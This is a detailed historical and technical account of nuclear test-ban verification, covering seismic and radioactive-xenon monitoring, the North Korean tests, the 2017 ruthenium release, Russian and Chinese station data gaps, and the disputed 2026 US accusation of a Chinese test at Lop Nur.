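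Soviet conduct is a better test of whether this trust mattered to governments. After ten years of meetings, Soviet experts still stayed away from technical workshops outside Geneva, and their government was still cautious about exchanging waveforms. In July 1986, a little over a year after Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador suggested that waveforms could make the system much more effective. In May 1987 a Soviet delegation visited the Norwegian arrays. Delegation member Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, reportedly called what he saw "amazing". The same experts had been meeting for a decade, so the change of leader explains the new openness much better than personal trust does.

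The experts already shared a vocabulary and knew where they disagreed, which probably helped once Moscow allowed closer cooperation. The group agreed on its second test within a year or so of the ambassador's speech.

### A substitute for a treaty?

A sceptic could say that the group let governments appear active while avoiding a test ban. In June 1985 Ronald Reagan sent a letter congratulating NORSAR on its new array, and that summer his administration declined to join the Soviet moratorium on testing. The United States was paying generously for research on monitoring a treaty it did not want. Technical work can also give governments reasons to delay, because there is always more to study. In 1984 the group was still recommending the full-scale exercise it had first proposed in 1978.

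Some of those involved thought the talks could be useful even if they produced no monitoring system. In 1976 Basham, who described Canada's support for the Swedish proposal as "belated and unenthusiastic", asked whether discussing cooperation might be useful dialogue in itself. A year later he was tempted to conclude that the group mattered most for its "visibility", since two dozen seismologists from East, West and non-aligned states had agreed on something.

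The best reply to the sceptic is that the group could not have displaced a treaty, because none was on offer. The three-power talks had broken down by the end of 1980, and the Reagan administration had military reasons for continuing to test. Disbanding the group would not have changed the administration's mind, and later negotiators would have had to start without a tested design. But this rebuts only the charge that the group prevented a treaty. It also means that eighteen years of technical progress did not lead governments to negotiate.

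### Whether preparation shortened the talks

Negotiations began in January 1994, after the Soviet Union had suspended testing in 1990 and the United States and Britain in 1992. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reproduces, the negotiators had to take the experts' work into account. In March the experts presented their plan for the third test, and the negotiators realised that they could transfer the test's data centre directly to the treaty organisation. They took most of the 50 primary stations from the test network. The experts also proposed the auxiliary network, which the negotiators changed only slightly before settling on 120 stations. The negotiators had no dispute like the one over magnitudes in 1959.

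However, twenty years of joint trials were not a condition for agreement. The same negotiators also agreed on 80 stations to detect radioactivity, 60 to detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 11 to detect sound in the oceans. Seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies, according to NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). For the other three, governments had shared little knowledge and run no comparable tests. An expert group formed towards the end of 1994 had to establish what each could do, and it finished in time. Many of its members came from the seismic group, so they had some experience to draw on.

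Negotiators left out optical sensors and electromagnetic pulse detectors because few countries understood them, and rejected a dedicated satellite system mainly because of its cost. The hardest disputes at the end were about which states had to ratify the treaty before it took effect and who would sit on its executive council, and work on seismometers could not have settled them.

The seismic preparations therefore probably shortened the talks by months at most, but they saved more time afterwards. When the treaty organisation began building its network in 1997, the Arlington centre was already issuing daily bulletins, and it kept issuing them until the new centre in Vienna could take over. The United States donated the software, and many of the group's members went to work for the organisation or represented their countries there.

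Most of the system the treaty organisation took over was fairly recent. Its outline dates from 1978, but the software for matching signals, the decision to have one centre and the division into primary and auxiliary stations all came after 1988. The full-scale trial began only once governments were already negotiating. A group founded in the late 1980s might have produced much the same system if others had already built the arrays and trained the people.

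## Radioactivity monitoring, from fallout surveys to xenon detectors

The 1996 test-ban treaty also called for detectors of radioactive gas, but when governments agreed on its text, the machines that could measure traces of radioactive xenon worked only in laboratories. Engineers later developed field versions, and the first formally joined the treaty's network in 2010. Checking the air for radioactivity is a much older practice. It began as wartime espionage and became a public-health service in the 1950s, and the same stations often served both purposes.

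### The first Soviet bomb

In the autumn of 1944, Allied aircraft searched for xenon-133, a radioactive gas that reactors release, to learn how far Germany's nuclear work had progressed. They found no sign of an advanced programme. After the war, the US Air Force set up a secret unit to detect foreign nuclear tests. Burr (2009) uses declassified documents to describe how the unit detected the first Soviet test.

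On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane carried filters on a flight from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found radioactive traces on them. This was the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, so scientists needed more samples before they could believe this one. The Air Force sent up more flights. The United States also warned Britain that the radioactive air would pass north of Scotland, and Britain made special flights to sample it. Its next routine flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed the evidence. The US Navy had also been secretly collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington since April.

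Chemists at a private company, Tracerlab, and at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found fission products, the radioactive atoms that remain when uranium or plutonium nuclei split. They determined from the debris that the bomb had a plutonium core surrounded by uranium and had exploded between 27 and 30 August. The actual date was 29 August. On 20 September, CIA analysts repeated their estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. President Truman announced the test three days later.

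### One filter, two uses

After the BRAVO test of 1954, governments also had to find out how much radioactivity their own people were breathing and eating. In 1955 the US Weather Bureau coordinated 122 stations worldwide to track the fallout. The Air Force's weather service ran 23 of them and the State Department ran 31. That December the UN General Assembly set up a Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), with 15 member countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Its first report, in 1958, contained a world map of strontium-90, a fission product that resembles calcium and collects in bone. The map used data from 350 stations, most of them in the existing American system, so the first open international survey of fallout depended heavily on one of the countries producing it.

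Health officials and intelligence officers could use the same filter. Health officials measured how much strontium or iodine it had caught, while intelligence officers wanted the proportions of different isotopes (versions of an element with different atomic weights), which could reveal when a bomb had exploded and what it was made of. The US Public Health Service sent its readings every day to the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and the Weather Bureau. It argued that its network was needed more for Soviet tests than for American tests, because health agencies had no earlier reliable information about the amount of Soviet fallout.

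The Air Force also gave civilian scientists measurements from high-flying U-2 aircraft, according to *Nuisance to nemesis*, a dissertation on fallout and intelligence. The dissertation concludes that contaminated wheat and milk finally persuaded the White House to stop testing in the atmosphere. If that is right, monitoring contributed to the 1963 treaty mainly by showing why it was needed, not by making it verifiable.

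Countries without nuclear weapons had trouble getting monitoring instruments. When France was testing nuclear bombs in the Algerian Sahara, neighbouring Tunisia asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help measuring the fallout, and the agency refused. Tunisia got the equipment through a deal with American diplomats, who first cleared the deal with France.

Readings from the early instruments could also be misinterpreted. In October 1957, Irish weather stations recorded a rise in radioactivity that was attributed to nuclear tests, when the cause was a reactor fire at Windscale, across the Irish Sea. The stations' Geiger counters could measure how much radiation a sample gave off but could not identify the isotopes in it.

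### From air to spectrum

Seismic waves can reveal an explosion, but a large chemical explosion produces waves similar to those of a nuclear one. Fission products show that the explosion was nuclear. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the US government, found that seismometers could detect explosions well below a kiloton, but that proving such a small blast was nuclear would probably require radioactive debris or an on-site inspection.

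An explosion in the open air scatters radioactive particles, and the treaty's stations would very likely detect even an explosion with a yield of less than a ton almost anywhere. When the explosion is underground, the rock traps most of the particles. Xenon is harder to contain because it hardly reacts with anything, and it can seep out through cracks for weeks or months. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* points out that xenon's path is also easier to model because it stays in the air instead of settling on the ground.

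A station catches particles by pumping at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour through a filter for up to a day, according to Auer and Prior (2014), in *A new era of nuclear test verification*. Over a full day, that is at least 12,000 cubic metres, enough to fill about five Olympic swimming pools. A detector then measures the energies of the gamma rays coming from the filter. Every isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the peaks in a graph of the results, called a spectrum, identify the isotopes. The size of a peak shows how much of the isotope the filter holds.

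Xenon passes through a filter, so detecting it requires a separate machine. The machine takes in about ten cubic metres of air a day and uses charcoal to separate the xenon from the other gases. The French model, SPALAX, identifies the isotopes from a precise gamma spectrum. The Swedish SAUNA and the Russian ARIX use coincidence counting. A decaying xenon atom often emits an electron and a gamma ray or X-ray at almost the same moment, and these two models count only such pairs, which excludes most stray radiation.

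Xenon detectors measure extremely small quantities. In the 1990s the experts required them to detect one millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre of air. That is one decay every 1,000 seconds in each cubic metre, or about 860 a day in a ten-cubic-metre sample. Newer detectors are almost ten times more sensitive.

The stations send their spectra to Vienna, where completing a report on each sample takes about three days. Specialist laboratories regularly remeasure some samples as a check. To find the source, analysts use a computer model that follows the winds backwards from the station and maps the places the air could have passed over. This map usually covers a large region, so seismometers locate an underground test much more precisely. Analysts can also start from a suspicious seismic event and run the model forwards to predict which stations the gas should reach, and when.

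### Four isotopes of xenon

The treaty's stations measure four isotopes. Their half-lives, the time in which half the atoms decay, range from nine hours to twelve days. (The "m" marks atoms that hold extra energy.)

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 14 days | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.2 hours | practically none | practically none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 1% | practically none |
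| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | 16% | 0.07% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days | 44% | 4% |

The proportions differ between a test and a power reactor because an explosion creates its fission products in an instant, while reactor fuel produces them for more than a year. Suppose fission makes equal numbers of xenon-135 and xenon-133 atoms. In a reactor, each isotope builds up until its atoms decay as fast as new ones form, so the two become equally radioactive. Just after an explosion, the numbers are still equal, but xenon-135 is about 14 times as radioactive because its half-life is 9.2 hours, compared with 126 hours for xenon-133. Real releases are more complicated, partly because other fission products continue to decay into xenon. *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes by Absorption* says that the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 may be 10,000 times as high after an underground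 test as in a reactor's emissions.

Xenon-135 disappears within days, so a distant station often has to rely on the other three isotopes. Their ratios also give a rough date for an explosion if analysts know the ratio it produces at the start. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.25 days and xenon-131m has one of 11.8 days, so the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 doubles about every 9.5 days, ignoring xenon that forms later from other isotopes. North Korea tested a bomb on 12 February 2013, and a station at Takasaki in Japan collected both isotopes on 8 April, 55 days later. By then, the ratio would have grown to about 56 times its starting value. Auer and Prior report an age of 50 days for the sample. By this simple calculation, a ratio about 30% too low would account for the five-day difference.

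### Detectors that came after the treaty

The states that drafted the treaty planned to monitor xenon at only 40 of the 80 radioactivity stations because doing so worldwide was such a new idea. CTBTO's *Noble gas detection system reaches maturity* says that the technology "hardly existed" when the treaty opened for signature in 1996. Germany had already been sampling the air for radioactive noble gases since 1977, and the laboratory of its radiation-protection office now supports the treaty network, according to Brander, Bollhöfer and colleagues. But a laboratory with trained staff can use equipment that would fail at an unattended station in the Arctic.

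In 1999 the CTBTO began the International Noble Gas Experiment to develop machines for such stations. Only one prototype existed at the start. Several countries built their own designs, and the experiment tested them in the field. The systems generally exceeded the required sensitivity, and three manufacturers were soon selling suitable ones. On 19 August 2010 a station in Charlottesville, Virginia, became the first to have its xenon detector certified for the treaty network. By early 2011, 26 of the 40 stations were sending xenon data to Vienna. Development has continued, and the CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) reports that in 2025 France lent the organization a newer SPALAX for training station operators.

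Governments had agreed on this network without anything like the seismologists' twenty years of trials. Engineers then had a specification, a budget and a list of sites from the treaty, and they could add the xenon machines to stations that already had power and satellite links. But certifying the first machine took 14 years. The delay did little harm because the treaty was not in force. If it had entered into force in the late 1990s, its members would have spent most of the first decade without the best means of confirming a small underground test.

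The late start also meant that nobody had measured the xenon already in the world's air. As more detectors began work, scientists learned that medical isotope factories could release xenon with the same isotope ratios as a nuclear explosion. An earlier trial might have revealed this while governments could still write rules for the factories into the treaty. Researchers have been more careful with argon-37, a gas that forms when neutrons from an underground explosion hit calcium in the soil. *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) argues that scientists should study its civilian sources before anyone recommends adding argon to the network. It finds that a common type of power reactor would noticeably raise argon-37 levels at moderate distances only if operators accidentally restarted it without its degassing system running.

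### Xenon from medical isotope plants

Hospitals use technetium-99m to image the body. To make it, a plant exposes uranium to neutrons in a reactor for several days and then dissolves it, which releases xenon. The exposure is too short for the longer-lived xenon isotopes to build up fully. After four days, xenon-135 has reached its steady level, but xenon-133 is at only about 40% of its steady level and xenon-131m at about 20%. The mixture therefore resembles the fresh xenon from a nuclear explosion.

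A power reactor in North America or Europe releases between 10 million and 100 billion becquerels of xenon-133 a day. A medical isotope plant can release up to 1 quadrillion becquerels in a few hours, 10,000 times the most such a reactor releases in a day.

*Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution* (Hoffman and Berg, 2018) examines what happened when one of the largest producers of medical isotopes stopped production. The plant at Chalk River, in Canada, had dissolved irradiated material two or three times a week until October 2016. At many stations the typical concentration of xenon-133 barely changed afterwards, partly because other producers made more. In one month when Chalk River was not producing isotopes, emissions from a Belgian competitor were about 10% higher. The Canadian reactor also continued to release xenon, and many samples from Ottawa, about 180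 km away, had xenon isotope ratios more typical of an explosion than of a power reactor. Hoffman and Berg conclude that analysts who relied on these ratios alone would raise many false alarms.

The best remedy is emissions data from the plants. If an operator reports what it released and when, analysts can calculate how much xenon should have reached a station and see whether any of the xenon detected there remains unexplained. The Canadian and Belgian producers gave Hoffman and Berg such data. Since June 2013, six producers have pledged to cut their emissions and share information about them. Participation is voluntary, so a producer that wanted to hide its output from competitors could refuse.

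Scientists can also practise on emissions from known sources, as seismologists do on earthquakes. *Bayesian Inference for Source Reconstruction* tests a method for tracing radioactivity to its source. It uses emissions from Chalk River because their true origin was known.

### After the North Korean tests

North Korea exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. At the time, only ten stations were testing xenon detectors, and none was in East Asia. CTBTO scientists used their wind model to predict when gas from the test would reach Yellowknife, in northern Canada. The station there recorded more xenon-133 than usual about two weeks after the explosion. A mobile Swedish detector in South Korea also found xenon-133 and the shorter-lived xenon-133m.

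North Korea's second test, in May 2009, was larger, and 59 of the treaty's seismic stations detected it, but no station found any radioactivity from it. After the third test, in February 2013, the network found no radioactivity for seven weeks. Then stations at Takasaki, in Japan, and Ussuriysk, in Russia's far east, collected xenon whose isotope ratios fitted the date of the test and differed clearly from earlier readings at the same sites. The CTBTO was the only organisation to detect radioactivity attributable to the explosion. Because the two stations were in different countries, neither host could have invented the result on its own.

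Finding where the gas came from was harder. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* uses 57 measurements from four stations, including those that detected no gas, because they also rule out some routes the gas could have taken. The paper warns that unknown civilian sources could have contaminated the readings.

Xenon thus provided independent evidence for two of these three tests, all of which North Korea had announced. A government that sealed its test site well could probably avoid leaving such evidence. Wind can also carry a plume so that it misses every fixed station. The US Air Force deals with this by flying aircraft into the predicted path of the gas, which an international network of fixed stations cannot do.

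### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. All of the treaty network's radioactivity stations in the northern hemisphere, and some in the southern, picked up traces of the release. The CTBTO gave the data to member states and scientific institutions, which used them to estimate the risk to health. The accident also made the network temporarily less useful for its main purpose, detecting nuclear tests. Hoffman and Berg excluded nearly six months of xenon readings from their study because of interference from Fukushima.

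Japan had never hidden the accident at Fukushima, but no government reported a release when stations across Europe began to detect ruthenium-106, a fission product, in late September 2017. European countries had expanded their civilian networks after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, so they had many readings. The IAEA formally asked these networks for data. Concentrations ranged from 0.8 microbecquerels to 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*, too little to harm anyone in Europe.

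The samples contained almost no fission products except ruthenium. A damaged power reactor would have released many others, so the mixture pointed to a plant that reprocesses used nuclear fuel. The samples also held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days, compared with 372 for ruthenium-106. From the ratio of the two, the French nuclear safety institute, IRSN (2018), estimated that the fuel had left its reactor about two years earlier. In that time ruthenium-103 falls to about one part in 400,000 of its original amount, while a quarter of the ruthenium-106 remains. IRSN placed the release between the Volga and the Urals.

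In November 2017 Russia's weather service reported that ruthenium-106 at Argayash, 20 miles from the Mayak reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, had reached 986 times the previous month's level, according to Michigan Public (2017). Mayak denied any connection the same day. Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, said the ruthenium "did not come from a Rosatom facility". World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* records that Rosatom later repeated the denial.

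A Russian nuclear safety institute then convened a commission of scientists from Russia and six other European countries. It met in January and April 2018 but reached no joint conclusion about the source, according to ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators. The IAEA said it could not determine the location "without factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release". Nuclear Engineering International noted that the IAEA had listed only two reports from Russia.

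In 2019 Georg Steinhauser, Olivier Masson and colleagues published the most complete analysis, *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. It draws on 1,100 measurements of air and 200 of material that had settled on the ground. They ruled out a crashed satellite and a source in Romania, where concentrations had been high, and concluded that the release came from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak. European scientists suspected that Mayak had processed unusually fresh fuel to make a radioactive source for a neutrino experiment. Mayak later failed to deliver that source, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*.

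Leonid Bolshov, a Russian member of the commission, objected that the soil next to Mayak contained almost no ruthenium-106, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. This counts against a leak at ground level, but gas from a tall chimney can come down many kilometres away. The case for the southern Urals is strong because independent measurements from many countries agree with those of the Russian weather service. The wind models could not identify an exact site, so the case for Mayak in particular depends on the lack of any other likely plant in the area.

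Russia has never accepted responsibility. The commission gave Russian and Western scientists a chance to examine the evidence together, and Russian officials published some of the most incriminating readings, but neither changed Rosatom's position. A host state can also withhold readings, as in 2019, when several Russian stations in the treaty network stopped reporting after another accident.

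## 1996 to 2026: the International Monitoring System without a treaty in force

The Russian stations that stopped reporting in 2019 belong to the International Monitoring System (IMS), which negotiators designed for the 1996 test-ban treaty. The first stations began reporting to Vienna in 2000, and governments have paid for the system, hosted its instruments and used its data ever since, although the treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. In 2026 the United States accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion, which would have produced a signal far too small for the system to identify reliably. Both governments cited the system's data and drew opposite conclusions.

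### From the station to the governments

The complete system will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, or 337 facilities in all. In February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 facilities certified as meeting its technical requirements. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the same total for the end of 2025.

| Type | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 |
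| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations (sound in the oceans) | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations (very low-frequency sound in the air) | 60 | 54 |
| Radioactivity stations | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 |

Satellite, mobile and internet links carry the recordings to the data centre in Vienna, and data and analysis back to governments. The network transmitted about 36 gigabytes a day in 2025, nearly 12,000 times the daily traffic of the seismologists' 1991 trial.

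Equipment at each station signs the data digitally by calculating a short code from the recording and a secret key. If anyone alters the recording on its way to Vienna, the code no longer matches. The signature cannot show whether someone tampered with the sensor itself, and it cannot make a station send data if the station has stopped doing so.

Host states own and staff the stations (Oleson 2015, *Beyond the bomb*). The Western experts of 1958 had rejected this arrangement because they feared tampering. Digital signatures reduce that risk, as do stations in neighbouring countries, which record the same events.

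In 2015 the centre's analysts reviewed roughly 100 to 300 events on a normal day. They screen out those that are clearly natural, such as earthquakes deeper than anyone can drill, but "we don't decide whether an event is nuclear or non-nuclear in nature," Randy Bell, then the centre's director, told Oleson. The treaty's protocol leaves that judgement to states. Every signatory can get the same raw recordings and analysis, whether or not it has ratified the treaty.

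A government without trained analysts gains little from equal access to the data. Since 2022, the CTBTO has helped 17 states set up or revive national data centres, including Somalia and Latvia in 2025.

The system works well for events of a reasonable size. It located all six North Korean tests, and the area of uncertainty shrank from about 800 square kilometres for the first to about 100 for later ones, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025). Analysts can also use the system to dispel suspicion, as they did in October 2024 when they confirmed that two small tremors recorded in northern Iran were natural.

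### Tsunami warnings and research

The IMS was set up to verify the test-ban treaty, and member states at first resisted other uses. Bell recalled a concern that the data "were for test monitoring purposes only". The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people. The system's sensors had recorded the event, and member states quickly agreed that warning centres should have the data. By the end of 2025, 22 countries had signed agreements to receive the data for tsunami warnings.

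Scientists can also use IMS data for free, but they have to propose a project and sign a contract. At the end of 2025 there were only 28 contracts, covering 60 users in 13 countries. The IMS is still fairly closed by the standards of seismology, where anyone can download recordings from the American universities' earthquake network.

Researchers have used the system's data to follow whales and measure changes in ocean temperature. In February 2013 its infrasound stations recorded the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, in Russia. The direction of the sound kept changing at the nearest stations, so analysts could tell early on that the source was probably moving. Bell thought such work also helped with monitoring for nuclear tests. A scientist who finds a faint whale call in what an analyst regards as noise may develop a method that also finds smaller explosions.

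### Whether civilian benefits pay the bills

Everyday earthquake monitoring seems to keep stations working, provided that a country already pays for it. The clearest evidence comes from the auxiliary seismic stations, because the treaty makes the host state pay to run them. According to the CTBTO, this has been a serious difficulty for stations in developing countries that do not belong to a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union and a few governments have had to help where no such funding existed.

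Indonesia was hit hard by the 2004 tsunami and has clear reasons to value seismic data, but two of its auxiliary stations resumed operation only in 2025, the same year its formal agreement to host the system's stations entered into force. Indonesia also runs its own earthquake stations, so it may have had little need for these two. Of the 89 host states, 50 have signed such an agreement or arrangement.

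The American payment record is evidence against the idea that useful data secure a monitoring system's funding. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States lost its vote in the organisation in May 2007 because it owed $38 million. It was supposed to pay about $23 million a year, nearly a quarter of the budget. In 2002 the Bush administration decided to withhold about $800,000 a year meant for on-site inspections. Larger shortfalls followed, partly because of budget cuts and a missed deadline.

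The United States kept its access to the data throughout, as officials who opposed the treaty pointed out. Most of them seemed untroubled by the lost vote. Intelligence officials were more concerned, because the CTBTO could put stations in countries such as China and Iran, where the United States could not. They argued for paying in order to monitor rivals, and did not cite tsunami detection as a reason.

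Some people who distrust the treaty also support the network. In 2013, *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, recommended that the United States support the system's development. But it argued that the stations could not verify a ban on explosions of every size. A government can therefore value the instruments for its own purposes without moving closer to ratifying the treaty.

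The CTBTO ran short of money again in 2025. By the end of the year members had paid about 84% of their dues, compared with roughly 95% a year earlier. On a budget of $139 million, that would leave about $22 million unpaid. For 2026 and 2027 members agreed to a budget that does not rise with inflation, although many instruments are reaching the end of their working lives. The CTBTO has kept major equipment running longer than planned and warns that it cannot do so indefinitely. In August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the frozen budget and urged members to pay their arrears, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

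A treaty in force would not necessarily solve the problem. The chemical weapons ban has been in force since 1997, yet in November 2026 the agency that verifies compliance was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

### Late and missing data

China signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, in September 1996, but none of its 11 stations sent data to Vienna for more than 17 years. The first transmissions began on 1 January 2014, after the CTBTO's new head, Lassina Zerbo, chose China for his first official visit. Bell mentioned the benefits for Chinese disaster relief and research in CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014), but those benefits had existed all along, so they do not explain the timing.

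The CTBTO certified its first Chinese station in December 2016 and four more within a year. All five stopped transmitting in 2018 and resumed in August 2019. In April 2020 the US State Department accused China of "blocking the flow of data", but *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) reports the CTBTO's explanation that the testing period had ended and the two sides were still negotiating contracts for running the stations afterwards. A sixth station joined the five in 2025. That October, according to Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025), China began the certification process for two auxiliary seismic stations. China still has no general agreement with the CTBTO about hosting stations.

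The Russian interruption is harder to explain innocently. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. A Kremlin spokesman later appeared to confirm that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered missile. On 10 August the two radioactivity stations nearest the accident, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting, as The Independent reported. By 13 August only two of Russia's seven radioactivity stations were sending data, and two more had resumed by 20 August, according to Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*. (Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) counted four silent stations, where Webb's figures imply five.)

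Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) raised the question of how likely simultaneous failures were to happen by chance. If each station is independently out of action 5% of the time, the chance that at least four of seven are out at once is about one in 5,000. A fault in a shared communication link could cut off several stations together, so the calculation does not rule out the Russian explanation. But the failures began two days after the accident, at the two stations closest to it, so deliberate interference seems more likely.

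Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov replied that sending data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO had no mandate to investigate weapons development. Both claims had a legal basis, since the treaty was not in force and covers only nuclear explosions. Russia also accused the CTBTO of meddling by giving the public information about the stations. Although Russia could withhold its readings, others could still see that they were missing.

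In October 2023 Russia's parliament withdrew the country's 2000 ratification of the treaty, a step officials presented as a response to the American failure to ratify. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* that Russia remains a signatory and has kept its national laws for carrying out the treaty. Technical cooperation also continued. In spring 2025 the CTBTO trained Russian station operators at Dubna, the site of one of the stations that stopped sending data in 2019.

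### The accusation over Lop Nur

China exploded 45 nuclear devices between 1964 and 1996. Its main test site was at Lop Nur, in the western desert. On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear at first whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had muffled its tests by decoupling (exploding the device in a large cavity) and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations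 as a signatory. The United States also accused Russia of conducting small nuclear tests.

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, responded the same day. Rodgers and Bermudez quote him in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* as saying that the IMS had recorded nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the day of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. Floyd added that the IMS could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

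Five days later Li Song, the Chinese ambassador in Vienna, said that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). Floyd's statement did not show this, because a smaller or well-muffled explosion could have escaped detection. China also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also denied the American charge against it. In September a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman blamed the treaty's uncertain future primarily on Washington.

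The American government released its evidence on 17 February. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich time. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The station, Makanchi, is part of the IMS and about 450 miles (720 km) from Lop Nur.

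Floyd said in a second statement that day that the IMS had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and these data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only in the second statement, and suspects some contact between the CTBTO and the United States. But the statements do not contradict each other, since the first concerned reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes and the second was a response to questions about a specific minute that Yeaw had just made public. Still, governments and journalists could easily take the first to mean that the instruments had recorded nothing, and China used it that way. The CTBTO should have said from the start that explosions below its threshold remained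 possible.

### What seismologists could tell from one station

Seismologists usually identify an explosion by comparing its P-waves with its surface waves, but a magnitude 2.75 event produces surface waves too weak for this. They can instead compare P-waves with shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Explosions push outward, so they tend to produce relatively strong P-waves.

NORSAR, the Norwegian monitoring institute, found the same signal and published its assessment on 19 February. The P-waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion, but natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel that the evidence was not "really strong" or conclusive.

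The location was uncertain too. Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 59 km apart, and Osugi places them more than 100 km from the test site. Analysts with a single station depend on the direction of the waves. At 720 km, an error of five degrees shifts the estimated location sideways by about 63 km. The two events could therefore have happened in the same place, either at the test site or well outside it.

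The 12-second interval does not show whether there was an explosion. An underground explosion can leave a cavity that soon collapses and causes a second tremor, as Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes, but two small earthquakes can also follow each other closely. In an analysis quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the seismologist Steven Gibbons examined the recording labelled as the explosion and found another signal about ten seconds before it, from a similar direction. If these are the same two events, their order does not fit the collapse theory well, because the collapse should come after the explosion.

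Small seismic events are also common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the IMS recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 without knowing the exact time of the alleged test. A computer checked them for wave patterns similar to those of 76 earlier events, a method that can find signals the routine analysis misses. The search found 30 events in an area roughly the size of France, 12 of them on 22 June, while the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed only one event for the same three days. Judging by the time of day, most of the 30 probably came from mines and other industry, and no analyst had checked the automatic results. But with about ten such events a day, a faint signal from somewhere in the region is not unusual in itself.

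Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite photographs of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. China could have tested in another part of the site, or left no visible trace. The United States may also have secret intelligence. When Brumfiel asked whether it had evidence beyond the seismic readings, Yeaw declined to answer.

A larger event would have been much easier to judge. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to the test site. Its ground motion was about 110 times greater than that of a magnitude 2.75 event, and stations as far away as Alaska recorded it well. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that the 2022 event's waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes there more than those of past nuclear tests.

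### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

The formula that seismologists used for Soviet and American tests gives a rough idea of how large an explosion would have been. If Y is the yield in kilotons, the constants for Semipalatinsk give log₁₀(Y) = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 ≈ −2.27, so Y is about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5 tonnes. The Nevada constants give about 36 tonnes.

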